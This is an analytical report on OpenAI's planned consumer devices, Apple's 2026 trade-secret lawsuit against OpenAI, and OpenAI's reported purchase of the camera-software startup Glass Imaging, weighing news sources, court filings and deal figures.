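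In January 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) notes that he did not promise it would go on sale by then. Four days later, Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026) described the same remarks as a scheduled release. The first account fits the court filing better, because OpenAI could show the device in 2026 and sell it in 2027.

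### A speaker with a camera

OpenAI's first hardware to reach customers was the Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for controlling the company's programming agent. OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a small keyboard maker, and it shipped in July 2026. The device Ive's team is developing is meant for a much wider public.

OpenAI has confirmed that this device exists. In November 2025, Altman and Ive said on stage that they had a working prototype, which Altman described as simple and less distracting than a smartphone. Nearly everything else reported about the device comes from anonymous sources.

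The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's first device could be a smart speaker, due in early 2027. It would have a built-in camera and learn about its users and their surroundings, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

Bloomberg reported more details on 14 July, citing people familiar with the project. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026), a summary of that report, describes the speaker as having no screen and running on a rechargeable battery, so its owner can carry it from room to room. It would control appliances, play media, answer questions and respond to messages. It would hold conversations using GPT-Live, a voice model OpenAI had released that month, and read personal information such as emails to learn about its owner. Over time it is supposed to start offering help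 without being asked.

Some mechanical parts would move by themselves to make the speaker seem alive. OpenAI staff call the device a home computer, not a speaker, according to *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026).

A second Bloomberg report, on 6 August, described the device's shape. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) summarises the description as a metal doughnut the size of a hockey puck (about 76 mm across and 25 mm thick). Parts of it would move when it responds, and lights would show when it is listening. Bloomberg gave a price of $300 to $400 and a launch in 2027.

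The speaker's price is the least certain of these details. Zhang (张, 2026) expected $200 to $300 in *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光*, a Chinese overview of OpenAI's hardware plans from late July, but OpenAI can still change the price until the speaker goes on sale.

The main features are better supported. Two news organisations with their own sources described a speaker with a camera, due to go on sale in 2027, and OpenAI's court filing is consistent with that date. A person familiar with the plans also told Forlini and Herrera in July that the design was final. However, the two organisations may have relied on some of the same insiders, and the number of cameras is unclear, since Horne mentions one and TechSpot mentions several.

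In all these accounts, the camera is meant to show the AI model its surroundings, with no mention of taking pictures for the owner to keep. If that is right, the speaker needs pictures a model can interpret, which may not be the ones people find most attractive.

Zhang argues that the camera could set the speaker apart from older ones. A speaker that can only hear can't detect what is going on in a silent room, so it has to wait until someone speaks to it. With a camera, it might detect that its owner has started cooking and offer help at a suitable moment. Without that information, a speaker that started conversations would soon become a nuisance. However, people would have to let a machine that moves by itself watch their homes.

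### A lamp, glasses and earphones

Bloomberg reported that about five products were in development, including wearables, home robots and a possible smartphone replacement. Much less is known about most of them than about the speaker.

The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was developing a smart lamp. The known accounts don't give a date or price or mention a camera. The lamp could be one of the home robots Bloomberg reported on, but nothing confirms this.

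According to the same report, OpenAI was only considering AI glasses, and in July Forlini and Herrera still called them a rumour. No known report describes the hardware, but other companies' AI glasses often have a camera that lets the assistant see what the wearer sees, so OpenAI's would probably have one too.

In January 2026, reports described AI earphones code-named Sweetpea. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said in court filings that the device designed with Ive was neither a wearable nor worn in the ear. If the filings are accurate, the earphones can't be the first product, though Zhang still listed earphones as a possible later product in July. The known accounts of Sweetpea don't mention a camera, although Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, told Axios that he expected other companies to put cameras in earphones.

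Forlini and Herrera also mention rumours of a pin. The evidence for it is about as thin as for the glasses.

### A phone built around agents

More has been reported about the phone. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, first described it on 27 April 2026. He said it would be organised around AI agents that carry out tasks at the owner's request, rather than around separate apps, and that its interface would adapt to what the owner was doing.

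Kuo argued that OpenAI needs a phone because no other device captures as much about a person's current situation, including location, activity and messages. An agent needs that context to act usefully, for example to detect that its owner is on a train and about to miss a meeting. He also argued that OpenAI would need to control both the hardware and the operating system, since an ordinary app can access only the data the operating system allows. Altman posted the same day that it was time to rethink how operating systems and user interfaces work, but he did not confirm that OpenAI was making a phone.

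Zhang writes that by late July the phone was said to use a custom version of MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 chip and to enter mass production in the first half of 2027. Its most prominent specification was its image signal processor. Zhang also writes that Sunny Optical, a Chinese supplier of lenses and camera modules, had won orders for two OpenAI devices, and infers that the orders were probably for camera modules.

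The emphasis on the image signal processor (ISP) is the closest known link between OpenAI's plans and Glass Imaging's kind of work, and it appeared almost two months before the first report of the purchase. It suggests that OpenAI was probably paying attention to image processing for the phone. But all phones need an ISP, and MediaTek includes one in its standard chips, so the emphasis alone does not show that OpenAI wanted a neural network to do the ISP's work.

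In November the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, citing supply-chain sources, reported that FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of the iPhone manufacturer Foxconn, had won an order to assemble the phone. *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (Keverenge, 2026) gives late 2027 or 2028 as the possible launch date and says the operating system is still unknown. *Saját AI-telefont gyárt az OpenAI a Foxconnal* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) names three other suppliers, Luxshare Precision, Lingyi iTech and AAC Technologies, and notes that OpenAI had confirmed neither the order nor a date.

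The July and November dates refer to different steps, since a factory starts production before a phone goes on sale. But phones usually reach shops within a few months of the start of production, so a launch in 2028 would probably mean the schedule had slipped. An assembly order is stronger evidence than a rumour about a design because it involves another company's production plans. However, the report of the order is anonymous, and companies sometimes cancel products after choosing a manufacturer.

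### Why OpenAI wants its own devices

Altman's public argument for the device is mostly about attention. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level* (2025) reports his view that smartphones bombard people with notifications and that OpenAI's device should feel calm. An assistant that knows its owner well could decide what is worth an interruption and deal with the rest. This depends on what Altman called "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life", which is the reason for the microphones, the camera and the access to email.

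Ive may have a more personal motive. Clive Grinyer, a friend for decades, told Forlini and Herrera that he thinks Ive feels some responsibility for what the iPhone did to people's attention and social lives.

Richard Ho, whom Zhang describes as OpenAI's head of hardware, says phones were not made for agents, which may have to work for hours, keep track of several tasks and come back when something changes. People use a phone in short sessions, opening an app, doing one thing and closing it. An always-on speaker has no app to open or close. Kuo's phone would solve the same problem by replacing the apps.

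Together, the speaker and the phone are less consistent with Altman's argument. According to ChannelNews' *OpenAI’s First Hardware Device Emerges*, he has said that he doesn't want to add another screen or app to people's lives. The speaker meets that aim, but a phone would probably have a screen. OpenAI could reply that its phone would replace a more distracting one, but it hasn't confirmed the phone or publicly explained how the two products fit together.

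ChannelNews also lists two business reasons: OpenAI would collect data from microphones and sensors that it can't find on the internet, and it would depend less on hardware from Apple, Microsoft and Google. On the iPhone, for example, Apple decides which sensors ChatGPT can use and when it can run in the background, while also offering an assistant of its own.

Forlini and Herrera add that OpenAI no longer has a clear lead in language models. If several companies' models are about equally good, a device in the kitchen gives people a reason to stay with one of them. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told them that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" to get more control over how people use its products. These motives are compatible with Altman's, and they better explain why OpenAI would pay for an entire hardware division instead of licensing its models to existing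 manufacturers.

### Will people buy them?

The best-known failure among AI devices is the AI Pin from Humane, a company founded by two former Apple employees. The pin clipped onto a shirt and answered spoken questions. It had a camera and a small projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. Humane raised $241 million, and The Information reports that Altman was an investor.

Humane's AI Pin went on sale in April 2024 for $699, plus $24 a month. Reviewers complained about slow or wrong answers, overheating and short battery life. Less than a year later, HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million, under half of what investors had put in, and the pins lost nearly all their functions. The Rabbit r1, a small handheld assistant from the same year, also flopped.

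OpenAI's speaker would avoid some of the pin's problems. It has more room for a battery and cooling, it can use the home's internet connection, and its owner can charge it overnight. Language models have also improved a lot since 2024, and OpenAI can adapt its own to the device, while Humane had to rely on other companies' models.

The pin also failed because a phone already did most of what it offered, and did it faster. The speaker faces the same problem because people can already talk to ChatGPT on their phones, and many own a speaker that plays music and turns off the lights. Wallace (2026), in *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, sees it as a rival to Amazon's speakers and no threat to the iPhone. Zhang writes that after nearly ten years, most screenless speakers are used mainly for alarms and weather reports.

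The comparison with Amazon's speakers could also favour OpenAI. Older voice assistants understood only a few kinds of request, so their owners learned to ask for little more than timers and songs. A speaker that can hold a conversation, see the room and answer messages could be useful much more often. Until people outside OpenAI have used the device, it is hard to predict whether it would be worth $300 to $400 to someone who already has the ChatGPT app.

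Sales of AI glasses are the best evidence that people will buy AI hardware. In January 2026, Qualcomm's Amon told Axios that the industry was shipping about 10 million pairs a year and could reach 100 million by 2026 or 2027. Qualcomm sells chips for such devices, so the forecast deserves less weight than the current figure. Many people also already wear glasses, which gives them an advantage over the pin and the speaker.

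At $350 each, OpenAI would have to sell about 18.6 million speakers to bring in as much as it paid for io, before paying for parts, staff or shops. The company could also count new ChatGPT subscriptions as a return, and it paid for io in shares, so the speaker doesn't have to recover the whole sum by itself. But sales that would be a modest success for a startup would be a poor result for OpenAI.

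OpenAI also has to learn manufacturing almost from the beginning. The keypad was a small product made with an experienced partner. A metal speaker with moving parts, cameras and a battery needs many more suppliers, and the moving parts have to survive years of use in a kitchen. OpenAI has hired many people who did this kind of work at Apple, but that hiring is central to Apple's trade-secret suit.

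Some critics doubt that people will trust OpenAI enough. Gary Sheng, who runs an AI agency called Hyperagent Labs, told Forlini and Herrera that "a beautiful object does not solve a trust deficit". Trust matters more for a device with a camera in the home than for a website, and neither Ive's design nor better pictures can fix a lack of it.

### The position in December 2026

OpenAI had apparently not unveiled the speaker by early December 2026. In July, Bloomberg's sources said the company still aimed to show it before the end of the year, but warned that the plan could change. If OpenAI misses that date, it could still begin selling the speaker in 2027. It gave the court the end of February as the earliest date and has not publicly promised a later one.

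The most recent news is about the phone. On 23 November, *OpenAI’s Reported AI Phone* (Ofonagoro, 2026) still described FIH's role as a report, so the phone remained unconfirmed seven months after Kuo's first account.

Apple could still disrupt both products. It has asked for a preliminary injunction that would stop OpenAI from using any of Apple's confidential information while the case continues, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). How much an injunction would delay a device depends on whether OpenAI used any of the disputed information to develop it.

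## Apple's trade-secret suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in the federal court in San Jose, California, on 10 July 2026. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) accuses former employees of stealing the company's hardware secrets for OpenAI's benefit. The other defendants are io Products, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan and the engineer Chang Liu.

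Four of the six claims fall under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. In the other two, Apple accuses Liu and Tan of breaking the confidentiality agreements they signed at Apple. The evidence comes mostly from messages and logs on Apple's laptops and servers, because Apple can see almost nothing of what happens inside OpenAI.

### What Apple alleges

Liu worked on iPhone electronics for eight years and left for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop and, within hours of leaving, told a colleague still at Apple, "I still have another computer". Around 9 February he found that a fault in Apple's login system still let him into its network storage, and he wrote to the colleague that this was "so funny".

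Apple says that over the next few weeks he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a file explaining how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards. Apple also says he used the colleague's work computer, told her what to study before her own interview at OpenAI, and asked her to switch to a private messaging app. She joined OpenAI in April.

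The allegations about job interviews centre on Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and ran product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Apple says he told candidates who were current Apple employees to bring "Actual parts" for "show and tell". The parts requested allegedly included batteries, circuit boards, shields and back glass in different colours. One candidate wrote that he hadn't known people could take such things from the office. Apple also alleges that OpenAI asked candidates for prototypes and design files, and that Tan used Apple's internal code names to ask about unreleased products.

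The complaint doesn't specify whether the batteries, boards and glass came from unreleased products. This matters a great deal for this part of the case, because a battery from an iPhone already on sale reveals little that a competitor couldn't learn by buying the phone and taking it apart.

Apple also accuses OpenAI and io of exploiting its suppliers. They allegedly got one partner to carry out a secret metal-finishing process for them by misleading it into thinking Apple had agreed. They asked another supplier, which works on power and batteries, questions that Apple says only insiders would know to ask. Tan allegedly emailed himself information about suppliers before he left Apple.

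Apple's allegation about metal finishing is its most direct claim that OpenAI used a trade secret, while its account of Liu is mainly about secrets being taken. OpenAI's planned speaker reportedly has a metal body, but Apple doesn't say which product the finish was for.

Apple argues that OpenAI's senior leaders directed all this as a strategy. Tan is the only one whose conduct it describes in any detail. Besides the interviews, Apple says that he and his colleagues gave new recruits an internal Apple document about security checks on departing staff before they resigned. In August Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

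### What Apple has to prove

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily work it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. To win under the federal act, Apple must show that its information meets this definition and that a defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly, for example through theft, deception or persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality. Taking a rival's product apart is lawful, and so is arriving at the same idea independently.

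Acquiring a trade secret improperly can be enough for liability, even if the secret is never used. If Liu knowingly downloaded secret files that he had no right to see, Apple could win against him even if he never opened them at OpenAI. To hold OpenAI responsible, Apple must also show that the company was connected to what he did.

In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed a similar suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she did so because xAI had pointed to eight departing employees but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI revised its complaint and lost again. Lin considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

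Apple's case is stronger on this point. Apple alleges requests for physical parts and questions that used secret code names, and it attributes some of these requests and questions to the head of OpenAI's hardware group.

Apple says it protects its trade secrets with confidentiality agreements, code names, locked buildings and file access limited to people who need it. It describes the login fault as rare and previously unknown, and says the few other people affected don't appear to have taken anything. OpenAI replies that former employees commonly keep access because Apple fails to shut it off. The law requires only reasonable precautions, so a single unknown fault probably wouldn't defeat Apple's claim, but a widespread failure that Apple knew about could do more damage.

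### More than 400 former Apple employees

Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. Hiring them was lawful in itself. California voids almost all agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and its courts won't keep someone out of a job on the theory that they will inevitably use what they know. Under the federal act, a judge also can't block someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know.

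Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made the same distinction in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He said hiring hundreds of Apple employees is legal in California, but OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. In Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*, he said coaching people on how to leave isn't illegal either and may be good business practice. That weakens the allegation about departing staff, except for the claim that the coaching relied on a confidential Apple document.

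The figure shows how heavily OpenAI has recruited from one company and how many people there have a duty to keep Apple's secrets, but not how many broke that duty, or even how many work on hardware. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in October to make forensic copies of the devices of 14 employees, at most 3.5% of the total. *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Apple's own lawyer told the judge OpenAI doesn't have "400 bad apples" but "a few".

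### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies the allegations. It first said that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" (Fortune, 2026). On 3 August it published a fuller reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), along with emails and text messages.

Apple claims that it raised its concerns in February and that OpenAI never responded. On 23 February, Apple's outside lawyer emailed a letter to Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, with a subject line about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. Thirteen minutes later, the lawyer thanked Chang for a phone call they had never had, in an email meant for a former Apple employee named Wang. Chang wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers that evening to ask whether the outside lawyer represented them.

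OpenAI did respond, though not to the substance of the letter. Its account is also incomplete. It says Apple's lawyers emailed the wrong person, but the lawyer who apologized the next day called only the second email a mistake. OpenAI therefore knew in February that Apple had a complaint of this kind. OpenAI says Apple didn't raise the lawsuit's specific allegations and then went silent for five months.

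The text messages show that Liu's former colleagues kept asking him for help. In February one of them asked for a reminder about a design and the name of an engineer who might know more. In March someone asked whom to contact about part of a power circuit, and Liu named several people and said where to find a diagram in a shared team folder. Another Apple employee on the thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread.

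These messages make it less likely that every contact Liu had with Apple's information was part of a theft. They also suggest some people at Apple were careless about confidentiality. But nobody in them asks Liu to download dozens of files, and they don't explain his message about the network storage or his advice to the colleague preparing for an interview.

OpenAI says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. Its August post doesn't address the parts he allegedly asked candidates to bring, or the metal-finishing process. Claims Journal reports that in an October court filing, OpenAI accused Apple of presenting ordinary job interviews as theft and trying to stop employees from leaving for a competitor.

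OpenAI might also argue that Apple stood by for two years while OpenAI spent heavily on hardware. A lawyer quoted in IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI* (2026) called this defence very weak, partly because a company can rely on it only if it has behaved properly itself.

### The case up to December 2026

After filing the suit, Apple offered not to seek an immediate injunction if OpenAI met five conditions, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*. The conditions included preserving all evidence and allowing forensic inspections of OpenAI's devices and accounts. Apple went on to ask for the injunction on 3 August.

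Two days later, OpenAI asked Judge Edward Davila to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim. OpenAI called its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct "at least equally plausible". According to MacRumors (2026), Apple responded that a case should go ahead when both sides have a plausible explanation. Apple also argued that it didn't have to describe its secrets in detail yet, since a public filing would reveal them. Cult of Mac reports that Apple cited a 2025 appeals court ruling to support this second argument.

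On 31 August Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. In its own filing that day, OpenAI called the allegations a "witch hunt" and blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures", according to Axios.

Judge Davila issued his first known order on evidence on 13 October. He told the defendants to hand over a limited set of records on a faster schedule and allowed Apple to question three individuals and a company representative under oath. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) stresses that the order doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. But the judge called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

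At a hearing the next day, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's proprietary information. He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device and file store that contained its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the inspections would cover only a small number of employees.

Hours before the hearing, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Apple. It said that a former employee who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts, and had then presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file claims of its own. Apple said that it had found no evidence for the accusation and called it a distraction.

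OpenAI also offered not to use the disputed information while the case continues. A company can promise not to use something it says it doesn't have, so the headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) overstates the offer by presenting it as a near-admission that OpenAI has the secrets.

In late October the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). As of early December, there were no reports of a later ruling, including on the injunction or on whether to dismiss the case.

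The injunction he described would ban the use of Apple's secrets, not the sale of OpenAI's devices. If OpenAI did use a disputed process to make the speaker, it would have to replace that process, and changing a metal finish or a circuit board shortly before production could take months.

The only known order affecting OpenAI's devices comes from a separate trademark case brought by iyO. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports that on 23 April Judge Trina Thompson barred OpenAI from using the "io" name for AI devices while that case continues. The order does not limit what OpenAI can build.

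### Glass Imaging and the suit

No known court filing or news report connects Glass Imaging with Apple's suit. Apple's complaint describes secrets about circuit boards, power chips, batteries, displays, sound and touch components, manufacturing, testing and suppliers. The only cameras in its account of the facts are security cameras. But Apple filed the complaint two months before news of the purchase broke, so the lack of any mention of Glass Imaging is weak evidence of how Apple sees the deal.

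Glass Imaging's founders, Ziv Attar and Tom Bishop, are in a very different position from Liu, who allegedly took files about current projects within weeks of leaving Apple. Both had worked on cameras at Apple before they started Glass Imaging in 2019, five years before io existed. Any unreleased Apple products they remembered would have gone on sale or become outdated long ago.

Apple says its employees must sign a confidentiality agreement that continues to bind them after they leave. An unpublished camera calibration method from 2017 could still be a trade secret if nobody outside Apple has worked it out.

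Glass Imaging's public record would help it against such a claim. The company patented a camera design in 2021, showed its anamorphic lens to the press in 2022, and described its neural network in a paper in June 2026. Apple could have examined all of these for signs of its own work. The federal act gives an owner three years to sue after it discovers the misuse or should have discovered it with reasonable care. Glass Imaging demonstrated its software on an iPhone in November 2023, so a claim based on what it revealed then might already be too late.

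That argument doesn't cover what the company has kept secret, including its exact lab procedure and how it scores the network during training. If Apple challenged those, Glass Imaging would need dated code, notes and test results to show it developed them independently.

The larger risk for OpenAI probably comes after the purchase. If a recent recruit from Apple gave Glass Imaging's engineers confidential details of an iPhone camera, even software originally developed without Apple's secrets could become part of a new dispute. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns about this kind of cross-contamination in its analysis of the Apple case, particularly when a company approaches suppliers without strict controls. OpenAI could reduce the risk by initially keeping former Apple camera engineers off the project and recording where each new method came from.

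## The purchase reported in September 2026

OpenAI bought Glass Imaging around the time Apple sued it, but it is unclear which came first. According to Constantin, the Wall Street Journal's sources said only that the purchase had happened quietly in recent months. Counted back from 14 September, that period could include dates before and after Apple's complaint of 10 July.

### How good the sourcing is

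The Journal's report of the purchase relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Only some of them gave the value of more than $300 million, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI buys smartphone camera startup Glass Imaging*. The sale was apparently complete, since Jeong (정, 2026) writes in *오픈AI, 카메라 기술 품었다⋯자체 AI 기기 개발 박차* that OpenAI had finished the takeover.

Neither company had confirmed any of this when Riley covered the story on the day it broke. A day later, they still hadn't announced the purchase, and OpenAI had not immediately answered a request for comment from the technology news site TechCrunch.

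Many outlets repeated the story but added little independent support. Even the startup's earlier valuation of about $100 million came from the Journal, although Constantin credits it to The Information. Nearly everything known about the deal comes from this one newspaper and its sources. The purchase is still very likely real, because several people described it and either company could easily have denied a false report. The $300 million figure is a little less certain.

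The report that Attar would develop an innovative camera for one of OpenAI's future devices doesn't seem to come from the Journal. On 14 September, Weisberg (וייזברג, 2026), in *הסטארט-אפ של זיו עטר הישראלי נמכר ל-OpenAI במעל 300 מיליון ד'*, repeated the Journal's remark that OpenAI's plans for the technology were unclear. That article ran in the Israeli business paper Globes, which published the camera claim the next day in the introduction to Gilad's profile of Attar, *היזם שנולד בעפולה ומכר סטארט־אפ ב־300 מיליון דולר ל־OpenAI* (גלעד, 2026). The introduction gives no source for the claim, which could come from someone who knows Attar or be a reasonable guess from what was already known about OpenAI's hardware.

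OpenAI's silence about the purchase is unusual. The company announced its agreement to buy Neptune, a Polish maker of tools for tracking the training of AI models, and called the deal a way to gain deeper insight into how models learn (OpenAI, 2025). In 2026 it also announced the purchase of Ona, which provides cloud infrastructure for programming agents. Those announcements gave customers and researchers information OpenAI wanted them to have. Announcing the purchase of a camera company would mostly have helped competitors predict devices OpenAI hadn't shown yet, which is probably reason enough to stay quiet. The Apple suit may have been another reason, if the purchase came after it.

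### "Camera maker" and "for $300 million"

*OpenAI buys smartphone camera maker Glass Imaging for $300 million* (Sunil, 2026) describes Glass Imaging as a camera maker, which it is not in the usual sense. It has built prototypes of its anamorphic lens, but the product that reached customers is software, which it licenses to companies that buy their lenses and sensors elsewhere. OpenAI didn't acquire a factory or a supply of camera modules, so it still needs suppliers for both.

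Glass Imaging's reported valuation was more than $300 million, so giving the price as $300 million is also inaccurate. A valuation can differ from what the buyer pays. The two differed for io because OpenAI already owned part of that company. There is no sign that OpenAI owned any of Glass Imaging beforehand, but the amount it pays could still differ from the valuation if part of the price depends on later events.

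### Terms that remain undisclosed

The known accounts leave out how OpenAI paid. It probably paid in shares, since it did so for io and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), for Neptune. If so, the $300 million figure depends on the value the two sides put on an OpenAI share, and the sellers could end up with much more or much less.

It is also unclear whether the Journal's $300 million figure includes payments that depend on staff staying. Buyers of small technology companies often hold back part of the price and pay it to employees who stay, over several years. If $100 million of the total were paid to employees in equal parts over four years, someone who left after one year would give up three quarters of their share, and the price of the company without its people would be closer to $200 million.

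It is also not known how many employees moved. Startupim, a database of Israeli startups, listed a team of 25 in August 2026, including vice-presidents for software, machine learning, product and business development. Employbl's entry, *Glass*, gives 5 to 20 employees, but its funding total predates the 2025 round, so 25 is the better figure, although such lists often miss people or keep those who have left.

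Glass Imaging does much of its research and algorithm work at a development centre in Israel, according to Halperin (הלפרין, 2026), in *דיווח*. OpenAI may not have had an office there for the staff. Globes' *OpenAI to manage Israel operations from abroad* (2026) reported that sources close to the company said in late July that it had no plans to open one. The engineers could work remotely, move to California or leave, or OpenAI could decide to open an office after all. If many of them left, OpenAI would lose people who know why the network and the lab procedure work the way they do, and documents rarely replace that knowledge completely.

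OpenAI probably gained control of Glass Imaging's patents. Reports describe a purchase of the company, which suggests that OpenAI bought its shares. In that case, the startup still owns the patents, so no transfer is needed. If OpenAI bought only selected assets and hired the staff, the contract would have to list each patent. Neither side has published the contract.

### Three rounds of funding

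Glass Imaging raised money in three rounds before the sale.

| Announced | Round | Amount | Led by | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Seed | $2.2 million | LDV Capital, GroundUP Ventures | $2.2 million |
| February 2024 | Extended seed | $9.3 million | GV | $11.5 million |
| May 2025 | Series A | $20 million | Insight Partners | $31.5 million |

Startup Intros, a database of funding rounds, dates Glass Imaging's first round to 22 March 2022 and names LDV Capital as the leader. Verdict dates an initial seed investment to 2021 and names LDV Capital and GroundUP Ventures as joint leaders. Both reports probably refer to the same investment, which the investors committed in 2021 and the company announced some months later.

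GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the second round. Future Ventures, Abstract Ventures and LDV Capital also invested, PetaPixel reported. Insight Partners led the third round and received a board seat for its managing director, Praveen Akkiraju, and an observer's seat for a colleague, according to the company's press release on Venture Capital Access Online. LDV Capital also had a board seat, which its founder, Evan Nisselson, took over in August 2022 when the firm's previous representative left to focus on running another company, according to an update to the firm's original post.

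The three rounds add up to $31.5 million, which rounds to $32 million or, to the nearest ten million, $30 million, so both reported totals are right. Employbl's figure of $11.5 million for the years before 2025 supports counting the $2.2 million and $9.3 million rounds separately. The word "extended" could also mean that the $9.3 million included the earlier $2.2 million, which would make the total $29.3 million.

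### How large the price is

The $300 million purchase price was about three times Glass Imaging's valuation of roughly $100 million in its 2025 funding round. Investors in that round put in $20 million. If the valuation included their money, they bought 20% of the company, a stake worth $60 million at the purchase price. If it didn't, they bought about 17%, worth $50 million. Their investment therefore grew about 2.5 to 3 times in little more than a year, assuming no new shares diluted their stake.

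The reported minimum price of $300 million is about 9.5 times the total that investors had put into Glass Imaging, and 4.6% of the $6.5 billion at which OpenAI valued io.

Glass Imaging had 25 employees, so OpenAI paid at least $12 million per employee. That is a high price for a group of engineers, but about a tenth of what OpenAI paid per employee for io.

The closest comparison in the camera business is Corephotonics, an Israeli startup that also developed smartphone cameras. Samsung bought it for $155 million in January 2019, according to headlines collected by CTech. Corephotonics had been suing Apple for patent infringement since 2017, so Samsung was buying patents that their owner thought strong enough to enforce in court. Glass Imaging, which had no known lawsuit of that kind, sold for about twice as much as Corephotonics and about fifteen times the $20 million that Apple reportedly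 paid for Attar's previous company, LinX.

The company's value has risen since 2025 partly because buyers pay more for software that has already passed a manufacturer's testing. When Insight Partners invested, GlassAI had run in demonstrations, but no phone with it was on sale. By the summer of 2026, Honor was selling one, and the video version ran on a Qualcomm chip. Glass Imaging's revenue and profits are not public, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the $300 million its licensing business could justify.

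### Paying for the team

OpenAI has mostly bought companies to recruit people from AI and related businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). Glass Imaging fits that pattern well. Its staff have already worked together on designing lenses, measuring cameras, training neural networks and making them run on phone chips. Hiring such a group one person at a time could take a year or more, and would mean approaching camera engineers at companies such as Apple, which has become riskier for OpenAI since the lawsuit. If Gilad is right that Attar will develop a camera for an OpenAI device, that also supports the view that OpenAI bought the company for its staff.

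The team alone doesn't explain the price very well, unless most of the $300 million turns out to be retention pay. At least $50 million of the price belonged to investors in the 2025 round, who won't do any work for OpenAI. If OpenAI had wanted only the people, it could have offered each of them several million dollars to change jobs and paid the investors nothing. California law would have done little to prevent this, but the employees would have had to leave behind the code, the trained networks and the lab.

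Large payments that depend on employees staying would be the best evidence for this reading. Assigning the engineers to unrelated work on OpenAI's devices and letting GlassAI lapse would also support it.

### Paying for the technology

OpenAI could have licensed GlassAI, as Honor did, so a purchase makes sense only if ownership gave it something a licence wouldn't. Saving on licence fees is unlikely to be the reason. Glass Imaging's fees aren't public, but at an assumed $1 per device, $300 million would pay for 300 million devices. Even at $10, it would pay for 30 million, far more than a company should expect to sell of its first speaker.

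Control is a better reason to buy the company rather than license its software. A licensee receives a finished network and has to wait for the supplier to change it, while an owner can alter the network, use the measuring lab at any time, and design a lens and a network together in private. Privacy matters to OpenAI, which is secretive about its hardware. Owning the software would also protect OpenAI if Apple or Samsung tried to buy Glass Imaging halfway through the development of a device.

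If this reading is right, OpenAI will probably keep the lab running, continue the patent applications and advertise jobs in optics and image processing. A device that used a neural network in place of an ordinary image signal processor would be almost conclusive evidence. The reported emphasis on image processing in OpenAI's phone gives slight support, though the report came from the supply chain and not from OpenAI.

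### Keeping it from rivals

Buying Glass Imaging to keep its software from competitors would probably not work, because they seem to have several good substitutes. Apple, Google and Samsung all have large camera teams, researchers have published similar neural networks, and Visionary.ai sells a competing product. Through GV's stake in Glass Imaging, Alphabet was also well placed to notice if Google's phones badly needed the software.

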